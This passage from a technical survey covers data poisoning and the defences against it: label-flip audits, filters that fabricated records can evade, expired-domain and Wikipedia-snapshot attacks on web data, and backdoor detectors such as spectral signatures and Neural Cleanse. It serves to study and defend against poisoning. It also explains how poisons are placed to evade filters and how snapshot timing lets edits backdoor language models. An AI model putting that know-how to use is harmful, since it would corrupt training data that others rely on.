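| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

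SPECTRE stops the truck attack, but it deletes a fifth of every class because it has no information about which class contains the flipped labels. The prototype audit does slightly better while deleting less than a third as many examples. It is also faster. Computing the DINOv2 features and retraining took 1.08 times as long as training one model, whereas SPECTRE requires training a poisoned model to examine before training the final one, which doubles the training time.

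The comparison slightly favours the prototype audit. The neighbour test flagged 2,981 and 2,728 photographs at its 0.5 cut-off, and Dey and Islam had the prototype audit delete the same number each time. They don't report how the trimmed version would perform with its own cut-off. SPECTRE also does far better if the defender knows which class to search. For dog to cat, it then catches 83% of the flips and removes 1,739 clean photographs, which is roughly comparable to the prototype audit, which catches 90% and removes 2,082. In a balanced dataset, the surplus of photographs labelled "cat" would identify the class, although Dey and Islam say that no defender has this information.

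The truck attack disappears after the audit because no truck looks much like a deer, whereas some dogs look enough like cats for part of the dog attack to survive. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted how many photographs of one class an attacker could relabel as another and still pass the neighbour test at 0.5. The count was 0 for truck to deer, 265 for dog to cat, 82 for cat to dog and 72 for car to truck. After the audit, the last three attacks still succeeded about 24% of the time. For dog to cat, not all of that is due to the attack, since a model trained on correct labels already mistakes 6% of the dogs with the trigger for cats. Only the attack with a count of zero disappeared, but among the other three the size of the count didn't predict how much of the attack would survive. Of the 90 possible pairs of classes, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models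 for only one of those.

Frozen features don't suit every detector. Activation clustering, which splits each class in two and looks for a suspicious cluster, had an AUROC of 0.903 within the "cat" class on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than guessing. It looks for structure that a network develops when it learns a backdoor, not for a mismatch between a photograph and its label, and DINOv2 had never learned this backdoor. If the flipped dogs form their own group inside the poisoned model's "cat" region, clustering can find them even though a neighbour test can't, because the photographs around them have the same label.

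### Better detection, worse model

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning on the DINOv2 features. For dog-to-cat flips, its AUROC was 0.959, slightly above the prototype audit's 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 photographs, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time on the model trained after confident learning, compared with 25.7% after the prototype audit. Confident learning had the higher AUROC for car-to-truck flips too, though it ranked far fewer of them near the top of its list.

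AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 photographs, but a defender deletes only about the top 5%. A method can have a high AUROC because it ranks most photographs with flipped labels in the top 10%, yet the defender will still miss any that fall below the cutoff.

The ranking of the flips doesn't fully explain how much of the attack survives either. A refined neighbour test, which uses the degree of similarity instead of a simple count, ranked the flips better than the plain version overall and near the top. Yet it left slightly more of the attack in place, 11.4% against 8.6% for truck to deer and 56.9% against 53.6% for dog to cat. This is presumably because some flips matter more to the backdoor than others, while a detection score counts them all equally.

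### Attackers who know the audit

The rankings so far apply to an attacker who ignores the audit. Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's features and scoring code, and limited the attack to label flips that would score below a set limit.

The ranking of the audits reversed when the attacker prepared for the prototype audit. That audit then found 1.4% of the dog-to-cat flips, while the plain neighbour test found 58.5% of them. The neighbour test was also harder to evade directly. At the same level of caution, the attacker could place 579 flips under the prototype audit's limit but only five under the neighbour test's. With k = 20, the neighbour score can take only 21 values, and Dey and Islam think this helps because the attacker can't lower a score in small steps.

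Beyond a certain point, catching more flipped labels gave almost no extra protection. Switching to an audit that the attacker hadn't prepared for did not produce a better model. In a separate comparison, in which the defender deleted 5% of the data, the unexpected audit caught 45% of the flips and the expected one caught 28%. Attack success was 22% with the unexpected audit and 24% with the expected one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three training runs.

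Evading the audit made the attack much less effective, however. Deleting data lowered attack success by only four or five percentage points in these tests. This implies that the evasive attacks would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no audit, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary version. A stronger attacker might do better, since the one in the study could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and didn't repeat the original search to account for the audit.

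All of these results come from one dataset, four pairs of classes, one network architecture, one trigger and a poison rate of 3%. CIFAR-10 also suits the method unusually well. DINOv2 learned from similar web photographs, and a simple neighbour vote on its features classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite images, where the neighbourhoods might be much less informative. CIFAR-10 also contains very few accidental label errors that could be flagged ahead of the flipped labels. The prototype audit deleted about 6% of the training set, and in a dataset with ImageNet's error rate, accidental errors alone could account for that many deletions.

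## Injection of fabricated records

An attacker who can only add records cannot change or remove the genuine ones, so the company in the running case keeps its 5,000 correctly labelled cat photographs. But the attacker can invent new photographs and often choose their labels, whereas someone who flips labels has to use existing photographs. This access is also easy to get. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that if a system trains on its users' data, a malicious user can inject records by opening an account.

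Fabricated records range from trivial to very hard to detect because the attacker can put anything in them. Without a filter, one extreme record can sometimes change a simple model as much as the attacker likes, but it is also the easiest kind to notice. Records inside the normal range are much harder to find but do less damage, so the attacker needs many of them or has to place them carefully.

### Attacks on all email and on one email

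*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate email. The attack is a version of the padded-spam attack described earlier, with tens of thousands of ordinary words in each email. When 1% of the training emails came from the attacker, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

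A held-out test or a check on email length would reveal this attack. When the attacker's emails made up 2% of the dataset, they contained about six times as many words as all the other emails combined.

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to make the filter block one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words likely to appear in it. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. As with other targeted attacks, held-out accuracy is of little use for detection.

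Nelson and colleagues also introduced RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), the filter mentioned earlier. The defender draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation, trains a spam filter on the 20, and counts its mistakes on the 50. The defender then adds the suspect email to the training set, retrains, and counts the mistakes again. After five draws, the defender averages the change and discards the email if it does significant harm. The training set is small so that a single email can have a visible effect, since it would hardly matter among 10,000.

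Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25. None of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two therefore caught every attack email without a false alarm, although Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so its effect may not show up in a validation set of old emails. A defender who knew which email to protect could add it to the validation set, but usually only the attacker knows which one it is.

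The test also requires a lot of computation for models that are slower to train than a word counter. With five draws, testing all 50,000 photographs in the running example would take about 250,000 extra training runs. Because RONI tests records one at a time, it could also miss poisoned records that do harm only as a group.

### Distance filters and the moving centre

An outlier filter is much cheaper because it looks at where a record lies, without measuring its effect on the model. Steinhardt and colleagues study two such filters for problems with two classes. Write μ(y) for the centre of class y, meaning the average of its records, and μ(y′) for the centre of the other class. The distance-to-centre filter, which they call the sphere defence, keeps a record (x, y) if

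‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r,

where r is a chosen radius. The slab filter looks only at position along the line between the two centres. It keeps the record if

|(x − μ(y)) · (μ(y) − μ(y′))| ≤ s,

where the dot is the inner product and s is another chosen limit.

Suppose each photograph has just two features. Four genuine cats lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their centre is (0, 0), and the dogs' centre is (4, 0). The company sets r = 2 and s = 5. A fabricated "cat" at (1.9, 0) passes the distance filter, but its slab score is 1.9 × 4 = 7.6, so the slab filter discards it for being too close to the dogs. A fabricated "cat" at (0, 1.9) is equally far from the cats' centre but has a slab score of 0, so it passes both filters.

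Now suppose the attacker wants the model to learn that a photograph at (3, 0) is a cat. It is 3 from the true centre, so the distance filter should discard it. But the company has to calculate the centre from everything labelled "cat", including the fabricated records. Here is what happens to the distance filter as the attacker adds copies at (3, 0):

| Poisons at (3, 0) | Calculated centre | Distance of each poison | Distance of the genuine cat at (−1, 0) |
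|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0) | 2.40, discarded | 1.60, kept |
| 2 | (1.00, 0) | 2.00, kept | 2.00, kept |
| 3 | (1.29, 0) | 1.71, kept | 2.29, discarded |

With three poisoned records, the filter keeps all of them and removes a genuine cat. If the company then recalculates the centre from the remaining records, the centre moves even further towards the dogs, to (1.67, 0).

To do this, the attacker needs poisons to make up a large share of the class. If a share e of the records in a class are poisons at the same point, their measured distance from the centre is (1 − e) times the true distance. Three poisons among seven records are 43% of the class. If poisons were 3% of the class, their measured distance would fall only from 3 to 2.91, and the filter would still discard them.

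Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in two real datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). The attacker could add 30 poisons for every 100 clean records. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset when the filters used the true centres, but the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish when the centres were calculated from the poisoned data. With five or fewer poisons per 100 clean records, both datasets remained resilient even with the calculated centres.

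### Why groups of poisons pass

An attacker with only a few poisoned records can still succeed by placing them inside the filter's limits. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this against the distance and slab filters and three others. The first of these three discards records that a model trained on all the data fits badly. The second finds the main directions in which the data vary and discards records that lie far outside them. The third discards any record far from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

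Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most three poisoned records per 100 clean ones. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most. They measured the error of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training records | Error before | Error after |
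|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate email | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

None of the earlier attacks tested got past the filters, because their designers hadn't planned for filtering. Adding existing records with flipped labels was also much less effective than the new attacks, which suggests that the freedom to invent inputs matters.

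The new attacks concentrate the poisons in a few places. Each poison's five closest neighbours are then other poisons, so it doesn't look isolated to the nearest-neighbour filter. The filter based on directions of variation tends to include the group's direction among the main ones. A model is also more likely to fit a group than a single odd record, so the poisons no longer have a high loss. Grouping doesn't get poisons past the distance and slab filters, because a small group barely moves the centres. To pass those, the attacker uses a program to find the most damaging positions that the filters allow.

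Koh and colleagues also prove that grouping poisons together needn't weaken an attack on the kinds of linear classifier they study. If the filter's limits are fixed and the region it allows for each class is convex (no dents or holes), the attacker can get the same model by placing all the poisons at two points, one per class. On Enron, that would mean about 124 fabricated emails split between the two points.

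A defender could raise the neighbour count from five to, say, 200, so that a group of 124 would look isolated again. But the filter would also tend to flag genuine types of email with fewer than 200 examples.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test set and the training method. When the company used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one they expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. The poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, which need not correspond to any grammatical text, so a person might spot them easily. Koh and colleagues note that clean-label poisons, by contrast, may fool an expert and still be statistical outliers. Which attack is harder to detect therefore depends partly on whether a person or a program checks the data.

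A rise in error from 3% to 24% would also be obvious to a company that had trained the same filter before, but a company training it for the first time might conclude that the task was hard.

### What a certified bound promises

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a more damaging one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the damage any set of added records could do, for a given dataset, filter and amount of poison.

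They start from the fact that loss is never negative, so a model's loss on the clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The company trains its model to minimise that total. The worst the attacker can do is therefore at most

min over θ of [ L(θ) + e · max ℓ(θ; x, y) ].

Here θ is a possible model, L(θ) is its average loss on the clean data, ℓ(θ; x, y) is its loss on one record, and e is the number of poisons per clean record. The maximum is over all records that the filter lets through. For any model, the worst poison is the permitted record with the highest loss, so a program can calculate the limit without trying every combination of poisons.

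When the filter knew the true class centres, the certified limit on error with 30 poisons per 100 clean records was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. IMDB was more vulnerable with the same kind of filter, as three poisons per 100 clean records raised the error from 12% to 23%. Its reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many ways to make poisons that the filter accepts as normal.

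The limits are approximate and rest on strong assumptions. The clean training data must be representative of the test data, and the filter must not discard clean records that matter much to the model. The loss must also be convex, which holds for the linear classifiers in these experiments (including the Dogfish classifier, which used features from an existing network) but not for a neural network trained from scratch. Calculating the limit requires the clean data, which a company under attack wouldn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage.

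The limit also applies only to average error, so it doesn't rule out a targeted attack on one photograph.

### References the attacker cannot move

These two studies, from 2017 and 2018, use small datasets and linear classifiers. They showed that an attacker can influence the reference a filter uses to judge records, a weakness that several later defences address. For example, Dey and Islam use frozen DINOv2 features, which the poisoned labels can't change.

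*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses the other class's centre instead. In a Beta Poisoning attack, the poisons lie near the centre of one class but have the label of the other. In the cat example, these are fabricated "cats" near (4, 0). They pull the calculated centre of the cats towards the dogs but leave the dogs' centre unchanged, because none of them has the label "dog". The defence therefore looks for "cats" that are suspiciously close to the dogs' centre. The defence depends on knowing the form of the attack, since an attacker who also added fabricated "dogs" could move that centre too.

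Another option is to judge new records against a base set of verified clean examples. *SAGE* (2026) argues that filters without such a set tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poisons. It adds that investigations of past incidents produce both confirmed poisons and confirmed clean records, but that existing defences use only one of the two. The *SAGE* method uses both and doesn't rely on the labels of the untrusted data. It needs far fewer human judgements than checking every label, but someone still has to find the first poisons.

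Outlier filters can also work on large collections from the web. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports an experiment on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, to which the researchers had added backdoor poisons. They scored each record by how much it differed from its neighbours and removed the most unusual 10%. After retraining, most of the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Ordinary performance barely changed, which may be because such collections contain many anomalies that can be removed without harm. This is weak evidence about fabricated records designed to pass a filter, though, because backdoor poisons share a trigger that can set them apart.

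### Near-duplicates and bursts

Placing poisons close together helps them pass a nearest-neighbour filter, but it also makes them look like copies. Comparing files reveals exact copies, and searching for records closer together in feature space than a set distance reveals near-duplicates. None of the five filters that Koh and colleagues tested looks for either. Their text attacks often included each poison two or three times, so removing exact copies would have deleted some poisons.

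They acknowledge this objection and answer that an attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. A near-duplicate check with a wider tolerance would catch lightly altered copies. The attacker could respond with more noise, but that spreads the poisons out and makes them more likely to fail the nearest-neighbour filter. On Enron, a basic version of the attack without grouping or several other improvements never raised the error above 10%. A wider tolerance would also catch harmless copies, since honest websites often repost the same photograph with a different crop or size.

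Burst detection checks when records arrive and where they come from. Suppose the company collects its photographs over 100 days, at about 500 a day. If arrivals are independent, the daily count typically varies by about 22. An attacker who uploads all 500 poisons in one day doubles that day's count, an increase about 22 times the usual variation. Uploading five a day for 100 days would be invisible in the daily counts. An attacker can also evade per-account counts by opening many accounts. Genuine uploads also come in bursts, such as when someone posts a holiday album, so a burst is a reason to check the records but doesn't prove an attack.

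### How fabricated records enter web data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get records into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates how an attacker would do it.

Many large image datasets are only lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. They bought some of the expired domains that ten such datasets linked to, served no images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

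This attacker replaces images instead of adding records and can't change the captions, but can still carry out a targeted attack. The attacker finds captions that mention, say, a frog, and uses the web addresses listed with those captions to serve the photograph they want the model to misclassify. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed the model's classification of the chosen photograph 60% of the time. By the limit described earlier, n·e² is about 0.0025, so no test of the whole dataset could detect the replaced images unless they were extremely unusual in some measurable way. But their captions don't match them, so comparing each image with its caption might find them.

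Attackers can also inject false text through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but many training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers revert it within the hour. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. An attacker could use the same method to plant documents that backdoor a language model.

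"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. The paper reports that volunteers make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the original edit and 90% within a day.

### What hashes and source records reveal

A content hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. If the people who compile a dataset publish a hash for each image, users can discard any downloaded image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack completely, provided the compilers calculated the hash before the attacker took over the domain, so they need to calculate it when they first collect the image. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired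 domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

The main problem with checking image hashes is that websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their images, which changes the hashes. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so discarding the rest would remove 62% of the surviving images. A mismatch is also almost no evidence of an attack. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the surviving images, about one mismatch in 6,000 would be a poisoned image. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

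Source records help narrow the list by showing where each record came from, when someone collected it, and who controlled the account or website. Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and also served altered images. In CC3M, they looked for visibly altered images and found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, and so had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

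Checking hashes and source records cannot identify data that was malicious from the start. If the attacker's photograph was already online when the company collected it, its hash will match, and the source record will correctly show that it came from an ordinary website. Similarly, a matching hash for a Wikipedia snapshot shows that the file is unchanged, but the file may still contain vandalism. For broader web crawls, Carlini and colleagues note that there is no trusted original to compare with. They suggest that users might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would force an attacker to control many of those sites, but it would also exclude anything published only once.

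Source records are more useful after a reviewer has found a poisoned example by other means. If the reviewer finds one of the 500 fabricated photographs, the company can look up the account that submitted it and remove its other uploads. An attacker who uploaded each photograph from a different account would lose only that one.

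## Backdoor poisoning

Gu and colleagues tested BadNets, an attack that patches photographs and relabels them, on street signs. They put a sticker on images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, according to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). The trained classifier read ordinary signs correctly but mistook any stop sign with the sticker for a speed limit.

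Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, because the test data doesn't contain the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class of CIFAR-10. The resulting models gave the attacker's label to about 90% of marked test images and classified 92–93% of unmarked images correctly, the same as a model trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in models of program code worked every time when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and warns that developers might prefer the poisoned model to a clean one.

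The attack depends on repetition, which is also its main weakness. The model can learn to label an obvious cat as "frog" only if the same pattern recurs and outweighs everything else in the picture. Backdoor detectors therefore usually search the poisoned model's own features, whereas label audits work better with features from an outside model.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' detector looks for the direction in which a class's features vary most. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then takes one class at a time:

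1. Compute the feature vector hᵢ of each photograph i in the class, and the average h̄ of all of them.
2. Subtract the average from each vector and find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred vectors vary most. In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are hᵢ − h̄.
3. Give each photograph the score ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².
4. Delete the photographs with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons the defender expects.

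After doing this for every class, the defender trains a new model on what remains.

Suppose there are just two features and ten photographs labelled "frog". Eight are real frogs and two are cats with the patch.

| Photographs | Features | After subtracting the average, (0, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frogs | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 frogs | (1, −1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −2) or (−1, −2) | 4 |
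| 2 patched cats | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 8 for the first feature and 48 for the second, so v is (0, 1) and only the second feature affects the score. If the defender expects two poisons, the method deletes three photographs: the two cats and one of the frogs that scored 4.

The method fails if the frogs differ more from each other than the cats do from the frogs. Suppose the first feature reflects whether the picture is a close-up, and the frogs' values are 4 and −4 instead of 1 and −1. The squares for that feature now add up to 128, so v becomes (1, 0). Every frog scores 16 and both cats score 0, so the method deletes three frogs and keeps the cats.

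In general, if poisons make up a share e of a class and their average lies a distance d from the clean average, the gap between the two groups adds

e(1 − e)d²

to the variance along the line joining the averages. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4. The ordinary variance in other directions has to be smaller than the total along this line, or v will point elsewhere. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if d² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 500 patched photographs among 5,500 labelled "frog", d would have to be about 8σ. With 50 it would have to be about 25σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the 6 is somewhat arbitrary.

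Real networks often separate the two groups this well. In most of Tran and colleagues' runs, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images in one class, the method removed all or nearly all of them. After retraining, the trigger usually worked about as rarely as it did on a model trained only on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because the trigger was too faint compared with the ordinary differences between photographs.

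Backdoors that worked less well also left a weaker trace. A single grey pixel, added to 250 photographs of planes labelled "bird", fooled the model 74% of the time, and the method missed 57 of the 250. When triggers worked at least 99% of the time, the method usually missed none. The 57 missed photographs were too few to keep the backdoor effective, and the grey pixel worked only 2% of the time after retraining.

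### Removing ordinary variation first

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, addresses the problem of the close-ups. It rescales the features so that clean photographs vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. If μ is the average of the clean photographs and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary separately and together, the whitened version of a feature vector h is

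C^(−1/2) (h − μ).

In the second version of the example, the frogs have a standard deviation of 4 in the first feature and 1 in the second. Whitening divides the first feature by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. This restores the first version of the example, in which the cats stand out.

The defender doesn't know which photographs are clean. Calculating C from all ten would defeat the purpose, because whitening a set of vectors with its own covariance makes the variance 1 in every direction, including the trigger's. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of unusual examples can't change much. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes the effect as amplifying the spectral signature.

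That amplification isn't reliable on every dataset. The same paper tested SPECTRE on distilled data, in which a small synthetic training set replaces a large real one. SPECTRE performed well on some datasets, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of labelled photographs, even though the testers specified which class to search.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues instead look for two separate groups within a class. A network labels a frog "frog" because of its frog features, but it labels a patched cat "frog" because of the patch, so the values in the network's last hidden layer (the activations) should differ between the two images.

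The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects these activations for each class, and compresses them to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each photograph to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. K-means produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

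Chen and colleagues suggest three:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half. If 500 of the 5,500 photographs labelled "frog" have the patch, the smaller cluster should hold about 9% of the class.
- **Silhouette score.** For each photograph, let a be its average distance to others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b). An average near 0 means that the split is artificial. Chen and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
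- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If the cluster is 500 patched cats, the new model has never learned the patch and will call most of them "cat". Chen and colleagues flag a cluster if more of its photographs go to some other single class than to the class on their label.

Clustering also makes human review more useful. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of the photographs in a suspicious "speed limit" cluster, which showed stop signs with a yellow note stuck to them. A reviewer might miss one such image among thousands but is unlikely to miss a whole page of them. In their experiments on handwritten digits, street signs and film reviews, k-means almost always separated the poisoned samples from the clean data.

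### When poisons do not separate

All these methods need the poisoned samples to form a distinguishable group in feature space, an assumption known as latent separability. This assumption is less likely to hold if there are fewer poisoned samples, the attacker spreads them over many classes, or the trigger is faint.

Spreading poisons across classes has much the same effect as using fewer of them, because the detectors search one class at a time. In one attack that Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker labeled each digit with the trigger as the next digit, so every class contained poisons. If the attacker in the running case spread 500 poisons evenly over ten classes, each class would contain 50. Tran and colleagues' condition would then require about three times the distance it requires when all 500 are in one class.

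*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean images don't separate well. Clean-label backdoors can be even harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures defence found none of the 100 poisons in most tests, even though the defender knew which class to search.

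Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They ran four detectors on six existing attacks and on two new ones designed to make poisons blend in with clean data in feature space. The fourth detector, SCAn, also relies on separation. Each attack used 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 0.3%. The table gives recall for the two new attacks and two older ones, BadNets and Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the whole photograph.

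| Detector | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 54% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE caught at least 96% of the poisoned samples from each of the six existing attacks, but almost none from the two new ones, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. After the defender deleted the samples SPECTRE flagged and retrained the model, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 95%. The other detectors did poorly even against the ordinary Blend attack, which was not designed to evade them, and activation clustering could have missed all of its poisoned samples.

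The number of false alarms also differs greatly between defenses. To catch 147 of the 150 BadNets poisons, spectral signatures deleted about 2,100 clean photographs, so about 7% of its deletions were correct. SPECTRE caught all 150 and deleted only about 100 clean ones. When there was no poison, spectral signatures still deleted 15% of the data, because it removes a fixed number of photographs from every class it searches. The company can use it to rank suspicious photographs, but not to determine whether there was an attack.

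Reducing the Blend attack to 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the data, made it weaker, and SPECTRE still found 84% of them. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues increased the number of poisons to 1,000. Even at the lower number, a boundary fitted with knowledge of which samples were poisoned could partly separate them from the clean ones.

The defender can also detect more poisons by changing the network. In a companion paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), SPECTRE found 90% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 78% of the Adaptive-Patch ones in CIFAR-10. This test used a network with 11 million parameters, whose features separated the poisons more clearly than those of the 270,000-parameter network in the first test. But SPECTRE found none of either attack's poisons in GTSRB, a dataset of German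 traffic sign images.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue in a companion paper that defenders should use their control over training to expose the poisons, rather than train a model as the attacker expects and hope that the poisons separate from the clean data. Defenders can choose a procedure that produces a poor classifier but a good detector. Confusion training aims to produce a model that no longer recognizes frogs but still associates the patch with the label "frog".

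The defender needs a base set, which must not contain the trigger. Training starts from a model trained normally on the suspect data. At each step, the program takes a batch of suspect photographs with their given labels and a batch from the base set with random wrong labels. It then adjusts the model to reduce

[ ℓ(suspect batch, given labels) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(base batch, wrong labels) ] / λ,

where ℓ is the loss and λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more. The program picks new wrong labels every time, so the model can't memorise them.

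The wrong labels break the link between real frogs and the label "frog". They have much less effect on the link between the patch and "frog", because no photograph in the base set has the patch. After training, the defender runs the model on every suspect photograph and flags those for which the prediction matches the photograph's given label. The model usually misclassifies a clean frog but still classifies a patched cat as "frog".

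In practice the defender repeats the procedure, each time dropping the photographs with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and training on the rest. Poisoned photographs therefore make up a growing share of the remaining data, and the trigger becomes easier to learn. The program also identifies which classes are likely to be poisoned and flags photographs only in those.

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on 11 attacks in CIFAR-10 and nine in GTSRB. Recall was at least 94% and the false positive rate at most 3.5% in every test. This held for both adaptive attacks, but they were designed to evade detectors that rely on separation, not confusion training. The false positive rate was highest for Adaptive-Blend in CIFAR-10. At that rate, with 0.3% of the data poisoned, a defender would delete about 1,700 clean photographs to catch 144 of 150 poisons.

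Those results used a base set of 2,000 photographs, which didn't need labels because the suspect model could supply good enough ones. With only 250, the false positive rate sometimes exceeded 20%, although the retrained models were still more than 91% accurate. Qi and colleagues also got unstable results with two of the four architectures they tried, which they attribute to those networks being harder to train.

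### Checks on the finished model

A company that downloads a trained model may never see the training data, but it can still try to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every photograph to a given class.

For each class c, a program searches for a pattern t and a mask m that minimise

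average of ℓ( f((1 − m) · x + m · t), c ) + λ|m|

over a set of clean photographs x. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0, which leaves the pixel as it was, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. f is the model, ℓ is the loss when its answer isn't c, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Suppose that turning any photograph into a "truck" or a "dog" means replacing at least 100 pixels, but nine are enough for "frog". Such a large difference suggests that someone has planted a shortcut to "frog", and the nine pixels should roughly match the patch.

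The method needs some clean photographs and enough access to the model to calculate how each pixel affects its output. It runs a separate search for each class, so a model with 1,000 classes takes 1,000 searches. If the company also has the training data, it can search that data for the reconstructed trigger.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that one small pattern works on every image. In Qi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded only 1% of the time after a defence based on Neural Cleanse. Blend, which covers the whole image, still succeeded 63% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. WaNet, which slightly warps the image without adding a pattern, succeeded 91% of the time. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes from the wider literature that older data-cleaning and trigger-reconstruction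 tools work against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers that differ from one image to the next.

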